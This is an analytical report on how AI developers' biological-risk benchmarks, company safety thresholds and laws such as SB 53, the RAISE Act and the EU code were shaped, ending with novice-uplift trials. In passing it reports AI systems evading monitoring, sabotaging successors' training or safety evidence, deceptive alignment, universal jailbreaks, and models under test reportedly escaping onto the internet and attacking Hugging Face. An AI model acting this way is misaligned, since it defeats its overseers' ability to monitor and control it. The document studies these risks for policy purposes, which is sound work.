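While models were failing, a cheap exam could largely settle whether they posed a biological threat. Once they began to pass, developers needed harder tests to assess the risk. Anthropic greatly expanded its set of biological evaluations and paid for longer studies of laboratory skill. The early choice of threat thus led to more work on the same threat. This looks like path dependence, but the extra work would have been worth doing even without anchoring, because a company that cannot rule out a catastrophe has good reason to keep investigating it.

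### Which risks the tests cover

Researchers who counted what the tests cover did not find that biology crowded out everything else. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmark questions with the four main risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It matched 1.7% of the questions to CBRN risks, 0.8% to hacking and 0.4% to loss of control over AI systems. Only five questions dealt with autonomy and none with AI systems that do AI research.

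These percentages imply a total of about 200,000 questions, so the count is broad, but it probably reflects general benchmarks more than tests for weapons. Just 17 questions were directly about CBRN capabilities, whereas WMDP alone has 1,681 on biology and chemistry. The researchers also matched questions to risks by their own judgement, and another team might have matched them differently. Given those limits, weapons had more coverage than hacking and loss of control, though all three had very little.

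*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. It found a pronounced imbalance toward familiar, well-understood risks and urged researchers to look beyond them. Anchoring could produce this imbalance, but it could also arise because nobody can write a good test question about a risk that nobody has described.

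*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that nine of twelve companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk, and that most companies did not explain why they had chosen some risks and left out others. Almost none had a process for finding new risks. A company without such a process may have chosen well at the beginning, but it has no dependable way to notice if its choice goes out of date.

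All of these studies count questions, benchmarks or kinds of risk. None measures how a developer divides its testing hours or money, which can be very different from what the counts suggest, since one trial with human participants may take more work than a thousand multiple-choice questions.

### Chemistry as a branch of biology

Chemistry got less attention than its early prominence would suggest. The AI threat model that drew wide notice in 2022 was about chemical weapons, but WMDP has about three biology questions for every chemistry question, and LAB-Bench and VCT are biology tests. Li and colleagues tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security from models, but left chemistry out because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. Later work, including that of McCaslin and colleagues, often treats "chemical and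 biological" as one subject.

Specialists in biology will tend to write tests about named organisms and how they spread. A chemical does not reproduce, so the harm depends on how much of it someone can make and release. That makes other abilities important, such as planning a synthesis, working out why a reaction failed and increasing production. A model could do badly on questions about known poisons and still be good at these things, or the other way round. If most of the people who design "chem-bio" tests come from biology, they may not notice that the tests leave these abilities out.

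A pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack, which is a reasonable argument for spending less on chemistry, but not for relying on biologists' tests to cover both. WMDP gave chemistry a smaller share of the work, but it did include a separate chemistry threat model, which covered problems such as buying materials without attracting attention.

### A framework from September 2026

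In September 2026, researchers were still studying the person who questions a chatbot. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for comparing how dangerous different models are. They assume an attacker who has "general scientific literacy but no domain expertise" and no laboratory, but can question a commercial model as often as necessary.

FUSE measures how much hazardous knowledge a model reveals in four-choice questions, how well it resists an automated attacker that keeps changing its approach over several turns, and how usable the dangerous material is when the model complies. Jin and colleagues ran the chemical and biological version on 12 commercial models released over 41 months. Knowledge increased in every model family, resistance improved in only some, and the harmful answers did not become less usable. Models with similar knowledge differed a great deal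 in resistance, so the knowledge score alone is a poor guide to what an attacker could get out of the finished product.

The framework leaves out agents that work for long periods, groups of cooperating agents, and anything that happens in the physical world. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this, and a university team can reasonably study one part of a problem. They also ran a small cybersecurity trial in which three models could use tools. Still, by 2026 a researcher starting afresh would have had little reason to assume that an attacker's AI would only answer questions. Jin and colleagues drew on existing expert-written benchmarks, and nearly all the well-known ones for biology consist of questions, which likely helps explain the framework's focus.

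### Tests of agents, hacking and deception

Other researchers had moved beyond the exam much earlier. The Alignment Research Center's team tested GPT-4 as an agent before its release in March 2023, and its successor organisation, METR, has continued to test agents on realistic tasks. In 2024 Google DeepMind published tests for dangerous capabilities that covered hacking, self-proliferation and a model's reasoning about itself. According to Ackerman and colleagues, those tests did not cover biological threats. Even WMDP, usually discussed as a biology test, has more questions about computer security than about biology and chemistry combined.

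By July 2025 some sets of tests were broad. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which builds on a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, reports tests in seven areas:

- hacking
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research that a model carries out without human control
- self-replication
- collusion between models

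Biology and chemistry share one of seven places. The tests for scheming most closely match the fear that a model might sabotage its developers' work, because they look for signs that it is pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

Companies were changing their policies at about the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections on manipulation, misaligned models and autonomous replication during 2025. These sections give staff a reason to build tests for those risks, though they don't guarantee good tests.

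Tests for agents are now a field of their own, though coverage is thin in some areas. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counted 40 core benchmarks. Nine dealt mainly with groups of agents, seven with agents' memory, and six with autonomy and control. None tested whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses the record of its earlier work to save space. That problem is unlikely to arise in a ten-minute chat, but it could when an agent works for days.

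The first serious test of an agent is older than all three biology benchmarks, so testers were paying attention to agents early on. Developers mostly added new tests alongside the biology exams, which they kept and made harder.

### Who runs the tests, and who pays

Staffing and budgets should be a better guide to an organisation's priorities than the number of test questions, because an organisation that changes its priorities has to reallocate staff and money. However, much less is known about staffing and budgets than about question counts.

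Outside specialists built many of the tests that companies use. SecureBio made VCT, several of its staff helped write WMDP, and two of the STREAM standard's eight authors work there. People from SecureBio also took part in the 2023 MIT classroom exercise and the March 2026 trial with novices. This helps explain why different companies ended up with similar biology tests. Sharing a supplier saves effort and makes results easier to compare, but agreement between two companies is then weaker evidence than it seems, because both may be relying on the same people's view of the threat.

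A few facts about funding are public, including WMDP's development cost. Open Philanthropy paid for LAB-Bench, which became a standard biology test, through a programme for difficult benchmarks for AI agents. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as saying it funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. These facts are too scattered to show how much anyone spent on biology compared with other threats.

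OpenAI's arrangements are better known because journalists have followed its reorganisations. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 the company placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work had included tests for dangerous capabilities, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over.

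A month later a dispute broke out over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after models the company was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and tools. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people in charge of biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

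OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* (2026). A source told the Financial Times that some people inside the company were anxious that it was not paying enough attention.

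On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected an earlier version and apologised for it. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and Constantin noted that neither side disputed the division of subjects among senior staff.

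So the argument is partly about whether several subject leaders who report to the head of safety still make up a team. How the work is divided matters more for threat models. AI self-improvement now has its own leader, which nobody would expect from an organisation still fixed on novices and weapons, but chemistry shares a leader with biology. Dividing the work by subject gives each leader a reason to ask for better tests of that subject, while somebody higher up, Jain in OpenAI's account, would have to notice a threat that belongs to none of them.

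News coverage of the dispute did not give the Preparedness team's size, its budget or the number of staff working on each subject. Two headcounts cover other parts of OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, that the number of people working on artificial general intelligence safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. In early 2026 the company moved its mission alignment team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Neither figure separates biology from other threats. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio would require headcounts and budgets for each subject, because lists of published tests are a weak substitute.

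## How did the early assumptions enter company thresholds and laws?

By May 2025, at least six large AI companies had set a threshold for models that could help people with little scientific training make a biological weapon. This focus on novices developed gradually. Anthropic's first threshold, from September 2023, gave no skill level for the attacker, and OpenAI's, from that December, covered experts as well as beginners. When companies revised these policies, they added novices or put less emphasis on experts. Lawmakers kept the 2023 list of dangers but mostly did not mention novices.

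Thresholds are easier to study than budgets because companies publish and date them. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The table compares the first wording of the thresholds with later wording. The later Anthropic wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026 and which the company still listed as current on 2 December. The later OpenAI wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company decided in August 2026 to rewrite. The OpenAI rows give the "High" level, at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release.

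| Company | Domain | First wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misuse, mainly known weapons | September 2023: the model substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | July 2026: the model significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
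| Anthropic | New weapons | March 2025: the model substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes | July 2026: the model can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic | Hacking | September 2023: an example of misuse, without its own threshold | July 2026: no threshold |
| Anthropic | Autonomy | September 2023: the model passes half of a set of tasks leading towards self-replication | July 2026: no replication threshold, but one for possible sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research |
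| OpenAI | Weapons | December 2023: an expert can develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training can create a CBRN threat | April 2025: a novice can create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI | Hacking | December 2023: the model finds valuable flaws in well-defended targets by itself, or carries out a detailed attack plan | April 2025: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
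| OpenAI | Persuasion | December 2023: the model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | April 2025: removed |
| OpenAI | Autonomy | December 2023: the model completes new research tasks that are a significant step towards improving itself | April 2025: the model is worth a strong mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher |
| Google DeepMind | Biological and other weapons | May 2024: the model significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, or an expert a new one | February 2025: the model significantly helps an actor with few resources cause mass casualties |
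| Google DeepMind | Manipulation | May 2024: no threshold | September 2025: the model can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm |

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic's first misuse threshold covered any model that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, whether by giving existing abilities to more people, cutting costs or making new kinds of attack possible. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic expected the danger to come first from attackers outside governments. This is similar to assuming that the attacker would be a novice, but attackers outside governments can also be experts. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist, for example, had a doctorate in virology.

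The other threshold in the first policy was for an AI system acting alone, although such agents hardly worked at the time. ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 as an agent, advised on a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a program that copied a language-model agent onto other computers in a small test network. Anthropic would spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt and count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. A model that passed half the tasks would cross the threshold.

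In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed the weapons threshold to cover help for novices. A model would now reach the threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, with no clear prospect that defences would improve to match.

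The same revision changed how Anthropic treated other risks. Anthropic stopped treating early signs of self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, because it now thought the level of ability it had tested for did not need them. It kept a set of software tasks as a checkpoint and added a threshold for models that could automate AI research. It put hacking on a list of abilities that needed more study, partly because the same skills help defenders. It left persuasion out altogether, on the grounds that nobody yet understood it well enough.

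Naming the attacker made the weapons threshold easier to apply, but also narrower. A model useful only to trained biologists could have crossed the 2023 threshold by enabling new methods of attack, but it would not obviously have crossed the October 2024 one. Anthropic filled this gap in March 2025 with a threshold for state programmes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version from that May, gives the full definition: a model would cross the threshold if a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists could use it to come close to matching a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

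The choice of attacker also affected security. In May 2025, Anthropic applied a set of safeguards called ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, but did not require its security measures to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the novice threat depends on many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It concluded that the few employees who could steal a model would add little to the risk.

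This makes sense if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, but a state that wants a copy of the model needs only one insider. Anthropic expected to require stronger security, designed to stop states, once a model could substantially help a state programme. Until then, the novice threat model influenced both whom the security team had to keep out and what the biologists tested.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 limits both weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. It replaces state programmes with "threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and requires that the weapon be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Three months later, in version 3.3, Anthropic changed this threshold again to match the threat it had in mind more closely.

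Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that could, with the model's help, design and use a new weapon without recruiting one of these specialists. The harm required is now comparable to the damage from COVID-19, which is less than the February wording required. The required ability is also more specific, which should make the threshold easier to test. Staff rewrote the expert threshold within three months, so they were not simply leaving old text in place.

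Hacking has no threshold in version 3.0 or any later version, and it is no longer on a list for further study. Two of the four current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover misaligned AI systems and automated research. The omission is odd because the company withheld its Mythos model from the public over what it could do to computer systems. That decision also shows that a company may act on a danger for which it has no threshold, though it hasn't said in advance at what point it would do so.

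The threshold for misaligned systems differs most from the picture of a person using a chatbot. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies. A model there might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety, without any customer or outside attacker being involved.

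According to Anthropic's version history and the change log in the latest text, the company revised the policy eight times in under three years. It introduced the threshold for automated research in October 2024 and has changed that threshold in four versions since. It also changed what a threshold commits it to. In the first policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if safeguards fell behind. Since version 3.0, each threshold has come with a plan for Anthropic and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot follow alone.

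Through all these changes, the phrase about people with basic technical backgrounds and the example of an undergraduate science degree stayed the same. Anthropic may have kept the phrase because it worked, or may also have given it less thought because the hard arguments were about automated research. General reluctance to revise is a poor explanation, since so much of the surrounding text changed.

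Anthropic did drop one useful safeguard against a fixed view of the threat. In October 2024, it promised that when it tested a model thoroughly, it would make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat model carrying substantial risk. In version 3.0, it promised instead to explain its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, which is easier than showing that nothing important is missing. The earlier promise may have been impossible to keep, but it gave staff a reason to look for threats they had missed.

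### What OpenAI kept and dropped

OpenAI tracked hacking from the beginning, along with CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It graded each risk from Low to Critical and described the list as almost certainly incomplete. For CBRN weapons, a model that helped existing experts create a known threat was graded Medium, because the experts could already do much of the work. A model was graded High if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat, or a person with training similar to an introductory biology course to create any CBRN threat.

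In April 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no part in its actual work. High now covers only novices who want to create known threats. Expert help counts only at Critical, and only if the resulting threat is new and highly dangerous. (A model that could make a biological weapon without human help, using connected laboratory equipment, would also be Critical.)

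Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model would have reached High if an expert used it to create a new but weak threat. OpenAI wanted to catch this case because it considered a weak new threat an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences would be much less effective. The revised framework no longer counts this case as High. The change made the framework simpler, but it removed that early warning and made the novice more central.

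OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", risks it studies but does not test for in the same way. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. It planned to research nuclear risks before radiological ones because nuclear risks were probably much more severe. Chemical weapons stayed in the main framework, but OpenAI decided to prioritise biological tests and use their results for both categories, because a biological weapon could do more harm. As a result, a model that was unusually capable in chemistry might go unnoticed.

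The cybersecurity section grew broader. OpenAI noted that a model that was good at hacking and able to work alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It therefore required protections against misaligned models before large-scale internal use, and protections against criminals before release. The policy described this danger more than a year before models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet in the summer of 2026.

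Persuasion was the largest category OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025. The 2023 risk levels ran from a model no more convincing than a poor article to one that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It continued to forbid the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence campaigns.

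A stolen election might not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, at least not in a way anyone could trace to a model. OpenAI therefore applied its definition consistently, and the disagreement is about the definition itself. The company tracks a risk closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and either immediate or impossible to put right. A biological attack easily meets these criteria, but harm that builds up slowly through millions of conversations does not.

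The requirement that a risk be measurable could also preserve early priorities. Fields with established tests meet it more easily, and biology had a head start in developing them. OpenAI said it moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to the research list because work on them was immature, though it promised to develop threat models and tests that could justify moving them back. It kept the part of the old autonomy category that covered AI improving itself, which it thought it could measure separately.

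### Measuring against the tools of 2021

OpenAI's novice threshold compares what a person can do with a model to what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The choice of year makes little difference at first, but a great deal later on. Let A(t) be what a novice can achieve with a new model in year t, and B(t) what the novice can achieve with the ordinary tools of that year. There are then two ways to measure uplift:

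uplift over 2021 = A(t) − B(2021)

uplift over today = A(t) − B(t)

Uplift measured against 2021 tools exceeds uplift measured against current tools by B(t) − B(2021), the amount ordinary tools have improved since 2021. In an invented example, a novice scores 10 out of 100 on a planning task with 2021 tools. Each year a new model adds 12 points to what ordinary tools can do, and free chatbots and search engines match it by the following year. A company that acts only at an uplift of 30 points will never act if it compares each model with the tools of its day, because it will measure 12 points every year. Measured against 2021 tools, the uplift is 12 points in the first year, 24 in the second and 36 in the third, when the company has to act.

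The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) argues for a fixed baseline year mainly because it stops the baseline from drifting upwards while the absolute danger grows. The Forum also warned that a fixed year may become too inflexible as other risks change. In the third year of the example, the company would be restricting a model that adds only 12 points to what anyone can get for free, so an attacker could use the free tools instead and lose little.

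OpenAI may relax its protections if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI still measures the level of danger against a 2021 baseline, but this rule lets it adjust its protections to what other developers have released since.

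Under Anthropic's first policy, a model might need fewer safeguards later if dangerous information became easier to find, but help from other companies' language models did not count. Otherwise, each company could have pointed to the others as a reason to relax its safeguards. By May 2025, Anthropic was using the online resources of 2023 as its baseline and assuming an attacker with money and up to a year to spend. For its latest threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes GPT-4, but OpenAI's 2021 baseline does not, so two companies worried about the same attackers can use different baselines.

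Researchers can't recreate 2021 conditions for volunteers, because a control group told to use only the internet will now find pages written by AI and search engines that answer with AI. The fourfold advantage that novices had in the March 2026 trial was over internet search, so their advantage over 2021 tools was probably larger. Anthropic admitted that its own comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice, and said it included the date to clarify the idea.

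Keeping an old reference point on purpose is nearly the opposite of anchoring, because it makes staff respond to the total change since 2021 rather than get used to each small step. But the comparison is between what a person can do with and without help, so it has no obvious meaning for an AI system that acts on its own. For self-improvement, OpenAI uses a different baseline, the productivity of its own researchers in 2024.

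### Google DeepMind takes out the expert and adds manipulation

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had thresholds for autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research. Biology had one threshold for amateurs and another for experts with a doctorate who wanted to develop something new. In February 2025, the company replaced both with a single chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold for actors with few resources. It also added levels for "deceptive alignment", the danger that a model might use its reasoning to evade human control while appearing to cooperate.

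In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, in a way that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months earlier, so two companies with access to much the same research moved in opposite directions on the same risk.

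Both moves are hard to explain as inertia because each company changed its list, but neither settles whether persuasion deserved a threshold. They also show that the amount a company changes its list is a poor measure of how well it responds to evidence. At least one of the two companies was probably mistaken about what the evidence required, unless their different definitions of severe harm fully explain their disagreement.

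### Why the weapons thresholds look alike

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that they used slight variations on one core threshold, which it called "non-expert uplift": whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with other resources. Most also had thresholds for more skilled attackers, but the low-skilled attacker was the only one all six agreed on.

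The Forum recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, because advice alone may not be enough to make a weapon. This is a more modest claim than saying novices are the greatest danger.

The companies could have reached the same threshold separately, because the reasoning behind it is simple. Far more people have studied some biology than have a doctorate in virology, so helping beginners would add the most potential attackers. Sandbrink made a similar point about access in a 2023 paper, which the Forum cited. Experts from universities, industry and government also took part in the Forum's discussions.

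There is also plenty of evidence of borrowing. OpenAI acknowledged that its five criteria for tracking a risk drew partly on Meta's framework, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards resembled Anthropic's. Anthropic wanted its policy to be "exportable", and had listed talks with other companies through the Forum among the reasons for its priorities. Its first policy followed a framework that ARC Evals and ARC founder Paul Christiano were developing.

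Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had risk levels for weapons that were very close to OpenAI's 2023 levels. At both companies, Medium meant helping an expert with a known threat, High meant helping an expert with a new threat or a less skilled person with a known one, and Critical meant helping an expert with a "highly dangerous" new threat. Two teams are unlikely to have arrived at this sequence independently. By the time the Forum made its comparison, OpenAI had adopted a simpler scheme, while Microsoft still had something like the old one.

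The texts differ in how they define the threshold. Every company requires the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but the Forum pointed out that none of these words has an agreed meaning. OpenAI compared models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with those of 2023, and Amazon and Meta with the tools currently available. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert be able to produce a weapon reliably, while Meta's referred to small groups with low or moderate skills.

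The companies agreed on whom to worry about, but they left open how much help matters or chose different amounts. If their agreement had come from shared measurements, it should have been closest on questions that measurements can answer, such as how much help matters and compared with what. It looks more like a shared concern that spread through the same experts, meetings and documents than like six separate readings of the evidence. Copying a sensible threshold is not a mistake, and common wording helps outsiders compare companies. But this agreement, like the companies' use of the same biology tests, is weak support for the novice threat model, and the Forum could not supply an independent judgement because its members wrote the policies.

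### The legal definitions

Concern about novices appeared in a government document before it appeared in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report on certain powerful models, which it defined partly by three dangers: enabling powerful hacking, escaping human control, and making it substantially easier for "non-experts" to develop or use CBRN weapons.

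The order came out seven weeks before OpenAI's framework and almost a year before Anthropic added people with basic technical backgrounds to its weapons threshold. But companies had raised the same concern before the order, for example in the GPT-4 System Card, so companies and governments probably influenced each other.

For most models, the order's reporting rules initially applied above 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the drafters had also thought about specialist software, which would mostly help people who already knew some biology.

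Three later texts each define harm differently. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. The table shows the June version. The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

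| Text | Weapons | Hacking | AI acting on its own | Manipulation | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts to develop or use | Automated discovery and use of flaws in many targets | Evading human control by deception or concealment | Not included | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Creation or use of CBRN weapons | Only as a serious crime by a model without meaningful human intervention | Any other serious crime of that kind | Not included | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
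| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Lowering barriers for attackers, or increasing the impact of CBRN attacks | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful people | No figure |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Expert-level help in creating or releasing CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Certain serious crimes without such oversight, or evading the control of the developer or user | Not included | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, from one incident |

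CBRN weapons, hacking and loss of control, all familiar concerns by the end of 2023, appear in some form in all four texts. The early categories are more firmly fixed in the laws than in the companies' thresholds. The legal definitions still include nuclear and radiological weapons, though OpenAI no longer sets thresholds for them and Anthropic has removed them from its weapons thresholds.

The later texts focus less on novices. SB 53 describes how good the model's help is, not who receives it, so help to either a doctorate-level chemist or a student would count. The EU code covers both lower barriers, the concern about novices, and greater impact, the concern about experts and states. The RAISE Act's weapons clause doesn't depend on the attacker's education.

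The American laws also cover much smaller disasters. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 both described harm to thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 covers harm to more than 50 people or damage of more than $1 billion, a dollar threshold less than a hundredth of the companies' figure. An attack with a modest amount of a chemical could meet that definition while doing far less harm than a pandemic, so the law gives companies more reason to take chemistry seriously than their own definitions do.

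SB 53's hacking clause covers an AI agent that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful supervision, which hardly anyone could have built in 2023. The clause seems to leave out a criminal who closely directs a model through each step of a break-in, so a person misusing a chatbot is the case this newer text covers least well. OpenAI's threshold would probably catch a model able to give that much help.

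Only the EU code includes manipulation. It came out three months after OpenAI removed persuasion and two months before Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold. The code may have influenced Google DeepMind, which would have had to address manipulation for European regulators anyway, but the dates alone cannot prove it.

SB 53 also sets a baseline, by excluding information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline therefore rises as ordinary public information improves, but not when another company releases a more helpful chatbot. Anthropic's first policy contained almost the same rule.

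That resemblance supports a broader claim in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The analysis describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The influence is clearest in what the laws require of companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level, and follow the framework.

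A law of this kind can preserve an old threat model even if no legislator believes in it, because the company still chooses the thresholds. The law sets a minimum list of harms and adds duties that cover more than customers' use of a chatbot, such as reporting to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use. But the company decides which attacker to imagine, what baseline to use for comparison, and how much help is too much.

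Companies can also keep their own definitions separate from the legal ones. In version 3.0 of its main safety policy, Anthropic declined to adopt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and used the phrase for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It handles the legal definition in a separate compliance document. A chemical attack that killed fifty people could therefore count as a catastrophe under the compliance document but fall well short of one under the main policy.

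## Was the novice the right attacker to plan for?

Planning for novices made sense in 2023, and there are still good reasons to guard against them. But no laboratory study has yet shown that an AI model makes a novice much more capable, and of the biological work on its platform that Anthropic has described, the most worrying came from trained scientists. Specialists deserved more attention than they got, especially from the people who design trials.

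### The argument and its weak points

The argument for concentrating on novices is that most people who might want to commit mass murder lack the skill to do it with biology. On this view, they mainly lack knowledge, and AI models can supply it, so attacks become more likely.

The claim about skill is mostly about how many people could carry out an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials that such an attack needs. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use this ability to cause mass death. Among 30,000 people, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people with some scientific education, the expected number would be 30.

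This calculation assumes that the will to attack and the skill to do it are unrelated, which may be wrong. An attack takes months of patient, secret work, and the people most drawn to mass violence may be the least able to keep that up. Anyone with the patience can also study biology. Some of the best-known biological attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist was a virologist, and the FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army laboratory had posted the anthrax letters of 2001. But this record doesn't settle the question, because it would look much the same if lack of skill had been holding everyone else back.

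Critics object most to the idea that a lack of knowledge is what stops people from carrying out biological attacks. Peppin and colleagues describe such an attack as a series of steps, from intention and design to making a live agent, testing it and releasing it. Information helps mainly with the early steps. The later ones require specialist training, a well-equipped laboratory and the right materials, so a better plan adds little if the laboratory work is still almost certain to fail.

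Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They think biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. SecureBio exists to reduce biological threats, so its staff may be inclined to see them as serious, but they also know better than most people what the laboratory work involves.

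The argument also requires AI to supply more of the missing knowledge than the internet does. A model may refuse to answer or answer wrongly, and a novice would have trouble noticing a mistake or knowing what to ask next. Controlled trials can test this part of the argument.

Even if more people became capable of an attack, the number of attacks might not rise in proportion, because suppliers can turn away suspicious customers and police can catch people while they prepare. But these defences have gaps. Britain advises companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders but does not require it, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

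### The trials of January 2024

The first two trials to compare language models with the internet tested planning. RAND, an American research institute, recruited 45 people with varying experience of biology and of language models. It randomly assigned groups to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model, then asked each group to plan a biological attack. The groups with a model did not score significantly higher.

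OpenAI's trial was larger, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Again, the people with GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the larger gain for experts is only a hint that they benefit more.

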